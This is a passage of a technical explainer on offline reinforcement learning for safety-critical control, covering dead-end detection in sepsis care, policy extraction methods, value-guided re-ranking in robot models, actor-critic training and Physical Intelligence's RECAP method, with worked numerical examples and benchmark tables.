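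End-of-life care causes a similar problem. Doctors sometimes reduce vasopressors because a patient is recovering, and sometimes because the family has chosen comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tested whether this could mislead a model that imitates doctors. The test raised patients' recorded lactate, a sign of severe illness that calls for more treatment under the guidelines, and left everything else unchanged. The model reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels. A second model, which was not given past doses and used a pessimistic critic, increased treatment by about 10%. The first model still scored better on standard evaluation.

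The experiment doesn't prove that withdrawal of care caused the bad advice, because the two models differed in several other ways and the records didn't label comfort care. But it shows that a model can score well even if its advice changes in the wrong direction as a patient gets worse.

Withdrawing treatment could also create false dead ends. Fatemi and colleagues counted a stay as ending in death even if it ended because doctors disconnected life support. If doctors always withdraw care from a certain kind of patient, the records for those patients contain only deaths, even if further treatment would have saved some of them. Another sepsis study, *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), excludes patients whose treatment was withdrawn.

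Fatemi and colleagues did not run a trial, which could settle whether the warnings help. They also did not test the method at another hospital or ask doctors to review the flagged treatments.

### Is it easier to learn what to avoid?

Fatemi and colleagues argue that learning which treatments to avoid is an exponentially smaller problem than learning which is best. A dead end leads only to failure or to other dead ends, so a program can learn its risk without knowing the value of any other state. Overestimating the risk everywhere else makes the caps stricter but leaves them valid. Finding the best treatment requires accurate values for the alternatives and for everything that might follow them.

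The argument is correct under its assumptions, but it depends heavily on them. The simplest way to meet them is to start every estimate at a risk of 1 and lower it only when the data justify doing so. Untried actions then keep a cap of 0, so the rule forbids the only escape if it is missing from the data. The program therefore needs less data to be cautious, but it doesn't need less data to be useful. The paper acknowledges that this causes false alarms, and that the assumptions may fail for neural networks, which can underestimate risk. It used such networks for sepsis, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

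A more practical option is to use the risk under the doctors' own policy, which can't be lower than the minimum risk. With the coin-flipping driver, the fast road to A has a risk of 0.4 and a cap of 0.6, instead of 0.1 and 0.9. The estimate doesn't depend on guesses about later actions that nobody tried. But it supports only a weaker warning, that the action is dangerous given what usually happens next.

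Confirming a dead end takes more data than ruling one out, because a single recovery is enough to rule it out, while confirming it requires every possible sequence of treatments to fail. With 25 treatment choices every four hours, there are about 244 million possible sequences in a single day, and the study had fewer than 20,000 patients.

The claim is most convincing for a common treatment that often had bad results in similar patients, provided that the records show how sick those patients were. A program can then advise against that treatment without ranking the rest. Ruling out one action is enough to decide what to do when there are only two, as in the driver's case, but a doctor who rules out five of 25 treatments still has to choose among the other 20.

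## Turning learned action values into a policy

If a car can only brake or swerve, its controller can score both actions with the critic and compare them. A robot arm's action at each step might consist of seven numbers, and even with only ten settings for each, its controller would have to score ten million combinations. The real settings are continuous, so the controller can't score them all. It has to search for an action with a good score or use a policy that has learned to output one. Deriving such a policy from a learned value function is called policy extraction.

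The search still favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, as it did with ten separate actions, but it can now also choose actions far outside the recorded range. Suppose the driver in situation B can steer by any angle, and the recorded angles are spread evenly from 0 to 10 degrees, with the crash risk falling steadily from 0.7 to 0.1. A critic that has learned this trend may extend it beyond the data, putting the risk at 0.04 for 11 degrees and at −0.02, an impossible probability, for 12 degrees. A search over all angles would then choose the sharpest turn the steering allows, although the car might skid at such angles.

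The standard extraction methods therefore favor actions that score highly and are close to the recorded ones. In these methods, higher values are better, so for a critic that predicts risk, Q stands for −Q_F and V for −V_F.

### Three extraction methods

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. It looks for the policy that maximises the average, over all recorded states and actions, of

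exp(α[Q(s,a) − V(s)]) × log π(a|s).

The logarithm alone gives ordinary imitation, which makes the recorded actions as likely as possible. The factor in front of it grows with the action's advantage, at a rate set by α. In situation A, braking has an advantage of +0.3 and swerving −0.3. With α at 1, the weights are 1.35 and 0.74, and a policy trained on the coin-flipping driver's records brakes 65% of the time. With α at 10, the weights are about 20 and 0.05, and the policy brakes 99.8% of the time. In D, both advantages are 0, so the policy still chooses each action half the time.

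DDPG+BC combines deep deterministic policy gradient, a method for climbing a value function, with behavioural cloning, another name for imitation. It maximises the average of

Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a|s),

where μ(s) is the policy's average action in state s. For the first term, the program works out which small change to the action would raise the critic's score fastest, and adjusts the policy in that direction. The second term pulls the policy back towards the recorded action. A large α now means more imitation, whereas in AWR it means less.

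The third method leaves the imitation policy as it is. At each step, the program draws N candidate actions from that policy and carries out the one with the highest score:

π(s) = the aᵢ with the highest Q(s,aᵢ), where a₁, …, a_N come from the imitation policy.

When N is 1, this is plain imitation, and a larger N means searching over more actions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* chose among sampled actions in much the same way.

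All three methods can improve on the average recorded angle of 5 degrees in the steering example, but they differ in how sharply they can steer. If the policy has a fixed spread of one degree, AWR with α at 10 steers by 8.4 degrees on average, and no value of α takes it past 10. DDPG+BC steers by 5 + 0.06/α degrees, which is 8 degrees with α at 0.02 but 17 with α at 0.005, far outside the data. Sampling averages 8 degrees with four candidates and 9.4 with sixteen. It stays within 10 degrees unless the imitation policy proposes a sharper turn. A real imitation policy occasionally does, and the critic then scores that candidate higher.

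### Comparing the methods

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested whether the choice among these methods matters. Offline reinforcement learning often did worse than simply imitating good examples. Park and colleagues suspected that the policy was the cause, though researchers usually blamed inaccurate value functions.

The experiments used only value-learning methods that do not depend on the policy, so that all three extraction methods could work from the same value function. These were implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates the value of the best recorded actions without scoring unrecorded ones, SARSA, and, for tasks with changeable goals, contrastive RL.

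The eight simulated environments included mazes for a four-legged robot, running and hopping robots, kitchen tasks, and a robot arm that worked from camera images. In each, the researchers separately varied the amounts of data for the value function and the policy, and tuned α or N for every combination. With eight repeats of each, the study took 15,488 training runs. The table gives average scores for seven of the 16 pairings of an environment with a value-learning method.

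| Environment | Value learning | AWR | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (exorl-walker) | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah (exorl-cheetah) | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Arm with camera | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Large maze, fixed goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large maze, fixed goal | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, counting the hopper, where it was one point behind, and the maze, where both methods scored zero. The exception was the camera-guided arm with IQL. The largest differences were on the walker and the cheetah, whose data came from programs that explored without pursuing the task. Those data presumably contained few good actions for AWR to copy.

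Varying the amounts of value data and policy data separately showed how much each method depended on the value function. AWR's results always improved with more policy data, while more value data alone did little in many settings. In a version of the maze where the goal could be anywhere, DDPG+BC behaved the same way when α was large, but value data mattered more when α was small. An intermediate α did well at every dataset size, including the smallest, 100,000 steps.

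In most environments, the extraction method made more difference than the value-learning method. The exception was the large maze with a fixed goal, where the robot received a reward only at the end of a long journey and the data contained poor routes. With SARSA's value function, all three extraction methods scored zero there. Predicting rare failures many steps ahead poses a similar problem, so the value-learning method may well matter more for a safety critic too.

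Park and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of AWR:

- AWR can only blend recorded actions, while DDPG+BC can follow the value function a little way beyond them. On the walker, AWR's actions clustered around the middle of the range and those of DDPG+BC spread out further.
- A few records can dominate the training. A record with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². With a large α and the smallest maze dataset, AWR's error kept falling on the training data but rose on held-out data.
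- The weights are always positive, so AWR makes even bad actions more likely. If a state occurs once in the records and the driver swerved there by mistake, the swerve might have a weight of 0.05, but it is the only action to copy. A large network that memorises each state separately will reproduce the swerve.

They advise always using a method like DDPG+BC and never AWR, but they tested only continuous actions. When there are few enough actions to score them all, as in the driver's table or the 25 treatments of the sepsis study, a controller can compare the scores directly and needs none of these methods.

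### Policies fail mostly in unfamiliar states

To find where the extracted policies went wrong, the same study then compared each policy's actions with an expert's on three sets of states: those in the training data, held-out states from the same dataset, and states the policy reached when it controlled the robot. The policies then continued learning online in six tasks.

In many of the tasks, the extra training reduced the third error and left the other two flat. The third error also tracked performance most closely. The policies had apparently learned about as much as they could for familiar states, and lost most of their performance in unfamiliar ones. The paper acknowledges that the measure can make a good policy seem badly wrong, for example when the policy passes an obstacle on the other side from the expert and both sides are equally good.

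One remedy is broader data. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to an expert's actions while collecting data for a maze task and for a robot hand that manipulates a pen. Policies trained on the noisier data generally did better, even though the examples were worse, because the data covered more states. When maze data was scarce, DDPG+BC benefited much more than AWR. The researchers recommend broad coverage over expert quality, particularly around the states a good policy would visit. This is easy to do in a simulator, but adding noise to a real car's steering can cause crashes.

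The other remedy corrects each action just before the robot carries it out:

a ← a + β × (the gradient of Q(s,a) with respect to a).

The gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and how steeply it rises. If the estimated risk falls by 0.06 per degree of steering and β is 20, the correction adds 1.2 degrees. This correction takes one line of code and leaves the critic fixed. A second version also keeps the critic fixed but continues training the policy on the states it encounters.

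Both versions outperformed both plain IQL and sampling on many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. However, the policies had been extracted with AWR, so part of the gain may come from making up for weak extraction in familiar states rather than from better handling of unfamiliar ones. The correction also relies on the critic where data are scarce. At 10 degrees in the steering example, it would push the car past the recorded angles.

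### Re-ranking a robot's proposed actions

*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) applied the sampling method to large robot policies trained by imitation on mixed data. These policies often attempted the right task but carried it out imprecisely. One of them, Octo, grasped a slippery pepper badly, dropped a mushroom before it was over the cloth, and held on to a piece of sushi for too long.

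V-GPS left the policy unchanged and added a critic that scored an action given a camera image and an instruction. The critic learned from about 175,000 recorded episodes from two kinds of robot arm. The last three steps of each episode earned a reward of 0 and all earlier steps −1, so actions that led to success sooner scored higher. The training method, Cal-QL, lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions, much as the conservative safety critic raised its failure estimates for them, but stops once a score has fallen to the value of a reference policy.

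At each step, the robot's policy proposed 50 actions, and V-GPS carried out the one with the highest score. On a real arm, the average success rate over six tasks, with 20 trials each, rose from 24% to 44%. The gain was largest for putting a mushroom on a cloth, from 35% to 70%, and smallest for putting a sweet potato on a cloth, from 30% to 35%. Scoring the candidates increased the time per decision about 1.6-fold, to 0.12 seconds, which was still fast enough for an arm that acted every 0.2 seconds.

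The gains in simulation were smaller. Across six tasks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 34% for a small version of Octo, from 24% to 27% for the much larger OpenVLA, and from 17% to 18% for a bigger version of Octo. The researchers tried six combinations of settings for each policy and reported the best, so even these gains may be slightly overstated. The small Octo's improvement came mostly from one task, putting an aubergine in a basket, where success rose from 49% to 84%.

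They used that task to check what each part contributed. Choosing among Octo's proposals at random left the success rate at 49%, so more candidates didn't help without the critic. The critic also needed sensible candidates, since it never succeeded when choosing among random proposals. The number of candidates mattered too, as the next table shows for two critics.

| Candidates per step | IQL critic | Cal-QL critic |
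|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 77% |
| 30 | 47% | 81% |
| 50 | 42% | 84% |
| 100 | 35% | 63% |

With 30 or more candidates, the robot performed worse with the IQL critic than without a critic. More candidates could only improve performance if the critic were perfect, so the decline must come from the IQL critic's errors. Cal-QL's pessimistic training postponed the problem but didn't remove it.

Cal-QL and IQL each train a policy as well as a critic. On two of the simulated tasks, Nakamoto and colleagues found that these policies always failed because they kept the gripper open. The recorded gripper commands were nearly all fully open or fully closed, but the policies used a normal distribution, which has only one peak. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action of such a policy is to drive straight into it. The failure therefore reflects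 the kind of policy more than the critics, which worked well with Octo.

### Later work on extraction

Newer policies can represent several peaks. A flow policy turns random numbers into an action over several small steps, so it can go left or right without averaging the two. But training it to raise the critic's score requires backpropagating through all the steps, which is slow and often unstable. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) avoids this by training the flow policy only to imitate. A second policy, which produces an action in one step, is trained both to score highly with the critic and to stay close to the flow policy's output. This keeps the principle of DDPG+BC, and the paper reports strong results across 73 simulated tasks.

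Other work ranks the methods differently. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the critic shouldn't train the policy at all when the dataset is fixed, because no new data will correct the critic's mistakes. They instead use the sampling method with a flow policy trained only to imitate.

With an IQL critic, the average success rate on 30 simulated tasks was 48% for a policy trained with the critic's help and 68% for imitation with re-ranking. Nearly half of that gain came from a single puzzle environment, where most of the improvement came from re-ranking rather than from keeping the critic out of the training. When the researchers let the critic re-rank the critic-trained policy's proposals in that puzzle, the policy's success rate rose from 32% to 72%. The best result of their own method was 78%, and the gap between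 72% and 78% is well within the variation between runs.

The study also re-ranked actions with a second critic. DDPG+BC trained its policy by gradient ascent on the same critic, so the two methods can be compared more closely. Re-ranking did as well or better in all six environments, averaging about 57% against 51% for DDPG+BC. This contradicts the 2024 ranking, in which sampling usually came second. A plausible reason is that the imitation policies were better, since a sampler can choose only among the actions they propose.

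Adding more candidates again hurt performance after a point. On a task with two cubes, the IQL critic reached 69% with two candidates and 77% with four, but only 62% with 32. Lin and colleagues see an advantage in being able to adjust N without retraining. The main limitation they name is that a good action may be missing from the candidates, which is also why Thananjeyan and colleagues added a separate recovery policy.

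The advice never to use AWR also looks too strong now. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) extracted policies from IQL critics for simulated running robots. On two datasets of expert behaviour, the gradient method failed at a setting where AWR kept a high return. The comparison isn't exact, because the same nominal setting doesn't move both policies equally far. Still, it makes sense that copying works well when nearly every recorded action is good.

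The main experiment used TD3+BC, a close relative of DDPG+BC. Its average score over nine tasks was 67 when the pull towards the data was strong, 42 when it was moderate and 19 when it was weak. Splitting the policy improvement into four smaller stages, each anchored to the policy from the stage before, raised these scores to 69, 80 and 41. The staged version is less sensitive to the strength of the pull, though its score also drops sharply when the pull is weak. This matters especially for offline learning, because an engineer who can't safely test the policy has no reliable way to tune that strength.

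*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also corrects actions at the last moment, applying the critic's gradient while a flow policy is still generating the action. The method first estimates the finished action in one large step and takes the gradient there. Taking it at the half-generated action would mislead the policy, because that action is mostly noise and the critic has never learned to score noisy actions. In simulated tasks, the method outperformed earlier methods that don't change how the policy is trained, and it was competitive with the best of those that train the policy on the critic.

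All three families remain in use. *Value Flows* (2025) samples candidates while learning offline and switches to a gradient method for later online training, where the aim is to tie the policy less closely to the old data. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) still uses AWR because it stays within the range of recorded actions, a limit that can be an advantage for a system that must avoid failure.

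### Re-ranking in current robot models

Re-ranking suits VLAs because it doesn't require retraining a very large network. Several recent systems use it, but their scores don't always estimate an action's outcome. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) draws eight candidates and scores them with a network that learned to prefer actions close to those recorded in successful attempts. Training this network requires no examples of failure, but the network may give a good action a low score merely because it differs from the recorded one. *RoVer* (2025) combines re-ranking with last-moment correction by training a separate model to score each candidate and predict a direction in which to improve it. Outside robotics, *Best-of-Q* (2026) uses a learned action-value function to choose among three actions proposed by an AI agent built on a vision-language model.

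*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) shows that ranking candidate actions sometimes achieves little. The study generated 16 candidates in each of 48 states and checked which ones succeeded. All of them succeeded in 32 states and none did in ten, so ranking could make a difference in only six. Ranking by a learned value score put a failing candidate first in all six. In pairs of one successful and one failing candidate from the same state, the score was higher for the successful one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six states are too few to judge the score, but even a perfect ranking would have raised the success rate only from 67% to 79%. Success in the ten states where every candidate failed required actions that the robot's policy hadn't proposed.

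## Training a policy from changes in predicted risk

A predictor of state risk can train a policy even if no critic has learned the risk of each action. The controller takes an action, looks up the predicted risk of the state it reaches, and scores the action by how far the risk fell. In situation A, where the risk is 0.4, braking lowers it to 0.1 and swerving raises it to 0.7, so training makes braking more likely there and swerving less likely. In situation D, the risk is 0.9 before and after either action, so the policy there doesn't change.

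Once training ends, the policy outputs actions directly and the controller no longer needs the predictor.

### From a change in risk to an advantage

The score for one step is the fall in risk:

δ = V_F(s) − V_F(s′),

where V_F(s′) is 1 if the next state is a failure and 0 if the episode has ended harmlessly. (With a discount, the second term becomes γV_F(s′).) The average score over the possible next states is the action's advantage, V_F(s) − Q_F(s,a), because Q_F(s,a) is the average risk of those states.

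The program uses the single next state it observed instead of the average over all possible next states, as Barto, Sutton and Watkins explain in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*.

That substitution brings in luck. A single score splits into two parts:

δ = [V_F(s) − Q_F(s,a)] + [Q_F(s,a) − V_F(s′)].

The first bracket is the advantage, and the second is luck, which averages zero. Suppose the next state in A already reveals whether the car has crashed. Braking then scores +0.4 nine times in ten and −0.6 otherwise, which averages +0.3. Swerving is the worse action, but it still scores +0.4 three times in ten. In D, each escape scores +0.9 and each crash −0.1, so the scores average zero even though no single score is zero.

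The scores for braking in A have a standard deviation of 0.3, as large as the advantage. If the advantage were 0.01 and the standard deviation stayed the same, the driver would have to brake about 900 times to reduce the standard error of the average score to 0.01.

To see how the scores change a policy, let the driver brake with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is a preference for braking. After each step, the program updates

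h ← h + α δ (b − p),

where b is 1 if the driver braked and 0 if the driver swerved. Suppose p is 0.5, α is 1, and each action leads to a state with that action's risk. Braking in A adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the preference. Swerving adds (−0.3) × (−0.5), which is also 0.15. Either way, the probability of braking rises to about 0.54.

The derivation assumes an accurate predictor, but some errors do no harm on average. If the predicted risk of A is 0.9 instead of 0.4, braking scores +0.8 and swerving +0.2. Braking then adds 0.4 to the preference for braking and swerving subtracts 0.1, so the average change is still +0.15. Errors about the next states are more serious. If the predicted risk after braking is 0.8 instead of 0.1, braking scores −0.4 and swerving −0.3, and the preference for braking falls by 0.025 on average. The predictor therefore has to be accurate in the states that the actions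 lead to, as it does for look-ahead with a model.

### The 1983 pole balancer

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) trained a policy this way in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. A pole was hinged at its base to a simulated cart, and the program had to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. The program divided the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into boxes and learned separate numbers for each box.

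The system's critic, which the paper calls the adaptive critic element, predicted failure from the current box. At each step, it compared its new prediction with the previous one and corrected the previous one by bootstrapping. Its action unit, the associative search element, held a preference for pushing left or right in each box, with random noise added so that it tried both. The system used the same error to correct the critic and score the pushes. Barto (1995) gives the rule for the action unit in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, which compares such critics to dopamine neurons. The rule strengthens an action that turns out better than predicted, weakens one that turns out worse, and makes no change if the prediction was right.

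A trace linked the two parts by recording the box and direction of each push the action unit gave the cart. Each record faded over the following steps. When the critic's error arrived, the program changed each preference in proportion to the error and to what was left of the record. If the record fades by a tenth at each step, a push made five steps before the latest one gets 59% (0.9⁵) as much credit or blame as the latest.

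With the trace alone, the program could learn only when the pole fell, and it would penalize every recent push, including any that had briefly saved the pole. The critic supplies a score at every step. At first it predicts no failures, so only an actual fall produces an error. That fall raises the predicted risk of the box just before it. On later attempts, the program also penalizes the push that leads into that box, even if the pole is still up. Predicted risk spreads backwards in this way, one stage at a time.

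Before its hundredth attempt, the system could balance the pole for more than 60,000 steps. BOXES, an earlier program, had no critic and punished states according to how soon a failure followed. It took about 600 attempts to reach 72,000 steps, though in a separate experiment.

The boxes made prediction easy because the critic could set the risk for each box independently. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, replaced them with neural networks that received the four measurements directly. Failure meant a pole more than 12 degrees from vertical or a cart more than 2.4 metres from the centre. After trying about 30 combinations of settings to find good ones, he compared one-layer and two-layer networks over ten runs of 500,000 steps each.

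| System | Steps per attempt | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| Random pushes | 12 | 40,000 |
| One layer, end of training | 16 | 27,000 |
| Two layers, end of training | 120,000 | 8,000 |

A one-layer network can represent a policy that balances the pole, since pushing towards the side where the pole is falling is close to a linear rule. But it can't represent the risk, which is high when the pole is falling to either side and lower in between, because a linear function can't be high at both ends and low in the middle. The one-layer system therefore probably failed because of its critic, not because the policy was too hard to represent. Even the successful version failed thousands of times, which would be unacceptable in a car, though it is acceptable in a simulator.

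### Policy gradients with a critic

The driver's update is an example of a policy gradient method. Such methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that most improves its average result. For each recorded action, the change is

α × score × the gradient of log π(a|s).

For the driver, that gradient is (b − p), which gives the rule above. The simplest score is the outcome of the episode, here −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A second score adds the state risk V_F(s) as a baseline, giving V_F(s) − 1 after a crash and V_F(s) otherwise. A third uses the change in predicted risk. The table compares the three scores for the coin-flipping driver, with α = 1, a perfect predictor, and actions that lead to states with their own risk.

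| Score | Average change in h in A | Standard deviation in A | Standard deviation in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| State risk plus outcome | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Change in predicted risk | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

All three push the policy in the same direction on average. The baseline helps most in D, where crashes are common whatever the driver does and would otherwise keep moving the policy back and forth. The change in risk removes the remaining randomness by using the critic's prediction instead of the actual outcome.

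Relying on the critic also exposes the policy update to the critic's errors. Sutton and Barto's textbook, which *Being Actor-Critic* quotes, reserves the name "actor-critic" for methods that bootstrap in this way, because only bootstrapping makes the result depend on the quality of the predictions. As the numerical example showed, an error in the current state's predicted risk acts like a poor baseline and cancels out, but an error in the next state's predicted risk can reverse the update.

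Ordinary policy gradients also require actions chosen by the current policy. After each update, the old records match the policy less closely, so the program has to collect new ones or reweight the old ones. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, limits how far each update can move the policy so that it can reuse each batch for several updates. Collecting new batches is quick in a simulator but slow on a physical robot.

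### RECAP

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a method that trains a VLA on changes in predicted value without policy gradients. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe it in *π\*0.6*. Their VLA generates actions with a flow model, which doesn't readily provide the log π(a|s) that policy gradients need. RECAP instead turns the problem into imitation with an extra input:

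1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each episode a success or a failure.
2. A value function learns to predict the number of steps left until success. Each step costs 1 and a failure adds a large penalty.
3. The program runs the value function on the recorded episodes and estimates each action's advantage from the change over the next 50 steps.
4. If the advantage is above a threshold, the program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the VLA's input. Otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative".
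5. The VLA learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, given these labels.
6. When the robot works, the program always supplies the "positive" label.

The value function is a network with 670 million parameters that takes camera images and the instruction as input. It learns from the final results of episodes, without bootstrapping. Its predictions combine speed with the chance of failure, so a fall in value may mean that the robot has lost time or is about to drop something.

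Before scaling, the advantage is

−50 + predicted steps left now − predicted steps left 50 steps later.

If the prediction drops from 400 to 350, the robot has made the expected progress and the advantage is 0. If it drops to 330, the advantage is +20, and if it rises to 420, the advantage is −70. The robot receives 50 commands a second, so the advantage compares predictions made about one second apart. Like the driver's δ, the advantage can be computed with only a state predictor and the recorded transition.

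The threshold differs between tasks. In most of the later training, about 40% of the robot's own actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, the share was about 10%. RECAP also labels human corrections positive, whatever their estimated advantage.

AWR copies better actions more strongly, but it still makes a bad action somewhat more likely. RECAP can train on the same action as an example of "negative" behaviour. If the data for a state contain only bad actions, though, the policy has to generalise from similar states to produce a "positive" action.

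If every action leads to a state with its own risk and the threshold is 0, the driver's records label braking in A always positive and swerving always negative, so the new policy, acting under "positive", always brakes. If the next state instead reveals whether the car crashed, 90% of the braking and 30% of the swerving is positive. If the driver chose between them by coin flip, braking makes up 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, of the positive records, so the new policy brakes 75% of the time. Another round of driving and training raises this to 90%.

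Amin and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of policy improves on the old one, but the proof applies to the true advantage. The labels come from single transitions, so they include luck, and they discard the size of the advantage. Suppose overtaking saves 10 steps 95% of the time and otherwise causes a crash that loses 1,000, while waiting saves and loses nothing. If the driver overtakes half the time, the average result is −20.25 steps. Waiting then has an advantage of about +20, a successful overtake about +30, and a crash about −980. A threshold of 25 labels only the successful overtakes positive, which are 47.5% of the records. The new policy would always overtake, doubling the crash rate from 2.5% to 5%. A value function can average out luck after the 50 steps, but not within them.

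#### Results on real robots

The researchers trained the value function and the VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let a two-armed robot practise folding laundry, making double espressos with a commercial machine, and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. They measured the success rate and throughput (successes per hour).

On the espresso task and the harder laundry task (measured with button-up shirts), practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The baseline was the same model after training on demonstrations of the task but before practice. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the harder laundry task.

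Two rounds of practice using only the robot's own attempts raised throughput by 50% for T-shirts and shorts. For box assembly, throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. Each of these rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. In most of the remaining box failures, the robot ran out of time.

Another experiment tested whether RECAP could remove one particular mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led it to fold the shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this needed no human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so the improvement may not have come from practice alone.

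RECAP also achieved by far the highest throughput in a comparison with AWR and PPO on T-shirts and shorts. All three used the same robot data. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower movements. PPO needed a tight limit on each update to stay stable, and it performed poorly with that limit. This is good evidence for RECAP, but only on one task, and AWR and PPO started from a model without RECAP's earlier training on advantage labels. PPO also works best with fresh data, which it didn't get here.

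Physical Intelligence ran the whole evaluation itself, and human raters decided which attempts had succeeded. The other gains partly reflect more data and, on most tasks, human corrections. The study has no comparison with a policy that only imitated the robot's successful attempts, which would have shown how much the advantage labels added.

### A reward for staying close to familiar images

In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) made that comparison with their own version of RECAP and also tried to improve its reward. With RECAP's reward, the value function can give similar values to a firm grasp and a shaky one at the same stage of the task, because it learns the difference only from later failures.

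DistAL uses the VLA's own vision network to measure how far each camera image is from the ten most similar images in the VLA's training data, and gives a lower reward for a larger distance. The idea is that a failing robot usually ends up in situations that aren't in its training data. Failed episodes keep their large penalty because the robot could otherwise earn a good score by staying still in a familiar position.

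All the methods in the simulated tests started from π0.5 and used the same 50 attempts per task. The table gives success rates for some of the test conditions and the average across all conditions.

| Method | Moved camera | Changed layout | Reworded instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VLA | 41.5% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| Imitation of successes | 41.2% | 77.5% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
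| RECAP-style labels | 61.9% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 77.2% |
| DistAL | 66.7% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |

Imitating the successes didn't help, so the small average gain from RECAP-style labels must come from the value function and the labels. But the labels made the robot much worse when the layout or the instruction changed. O'Mahoney and Havoutis think this is because the scene still looks familiar but the correct action is different. DistAL's average lead of 1.2 points over RECAP-style labels is small compared with the variation between training runs.

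On two real robot arms, the original VLA unplugged a network cable in 46% of attempts, compared with 72% for RECAP-style labels and 87% for DistAL. (The paper reports 50 attempts per method, which can't give exactly 87%, so one of these numbers is slightly off.) For pulling the lid off a pen, the rates were 42%, 48% and 52%, in the same order, and the researchers treat the two kinds of labels as tied. Failure to unplug the cable is easy to see, but the pen usually slipped from a grasp that looked correct.

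The distance measures unfamiliarity, which is only a rough substitute for risk. Like the pessimistic critic, it can penalise a new action that would have rescued the robot. The paper mentions this problem but doesn't test for it.

### Quality labels in three robot models

Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of label on three VLAs in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*. They rated 5,000 human demonstrations in a simulator, some hesitant or roundabout, from 1 to 5 by how steadily each one made progress. The VLAs received the rating as an extra input during training and always received a 5 when they controlled the robot. The ratings came from the simulator's record of object positions rather than a learned value function, so the study tests conditioning on quality but not RECAP's advantage estimates.

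Each model then trained on 354 demonstrations of 24 new tasks. The table compares the labels with plain imitation. The last column gives the gain averaged over three training runs and its standard deviation.

| VLA | Plain imitation | With quality labels | Relative gain | Relative gain, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 1.0% | 3.9% ± 5.8 |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 73.8% | 23.4% ± 45.4 |
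| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 8.1% | 5.6% ± 5.4 |

The 73.8% relative gain is less than four percentage points, because SmolVLA rarely succeeded to begin with. The labels helped in six of the nine training runs, made no difference in one and hurt in two. For X-VLA, discarding the worse half of the data worked better than using labels in all four comparisons.

One rating for a whole demonstration worked better than separate ratings for short stretches of it in five of six comparisons. However, separate ratings did slightly better for π0.5 when Yan and colleagues averaged over three runs. RECAP's labels are closer to the separate ratings, but they measure something different. Supplying a rating of 5 to ask for the best behaviour didn't always help, and it lowered SmolVLA's success rate by 2.4 points when the model had learned the new tasks without labels.

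In tests on a real robot arm with ten tasks, training π0.5 on simulated demonstrations raised its success rate from 9.6% to 31.7%. Adding quality labels raised it to 32.5%, or two more successes in 240 attempts.

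## Training a policy from corrections and recovery demonstrations

A policy can also learn what to do in a dangerous state by copying a teacher, which can be a person or a planning program. The training data pairs each state with the teacher's action, and the policy learns to output that action in similar states. For the driver, the data would include braking in situation A and swerving in B, and the policy could learn both without a value function or any estimate of the crash risk. The main difficulty is collecting data from states like A and B.

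### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

Good drivers seldom get into bad situations, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get out of them. Robot demonstrations have the same gap because they mostly show successful attempts. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to open a microwave and narrowly misses the handle. The camera shows that the gripper is empty, but the policy may start pulling anyway, because pulling always followed a successful grasp in its training data. The robot may then end up moving back and forth in front of the closed door.

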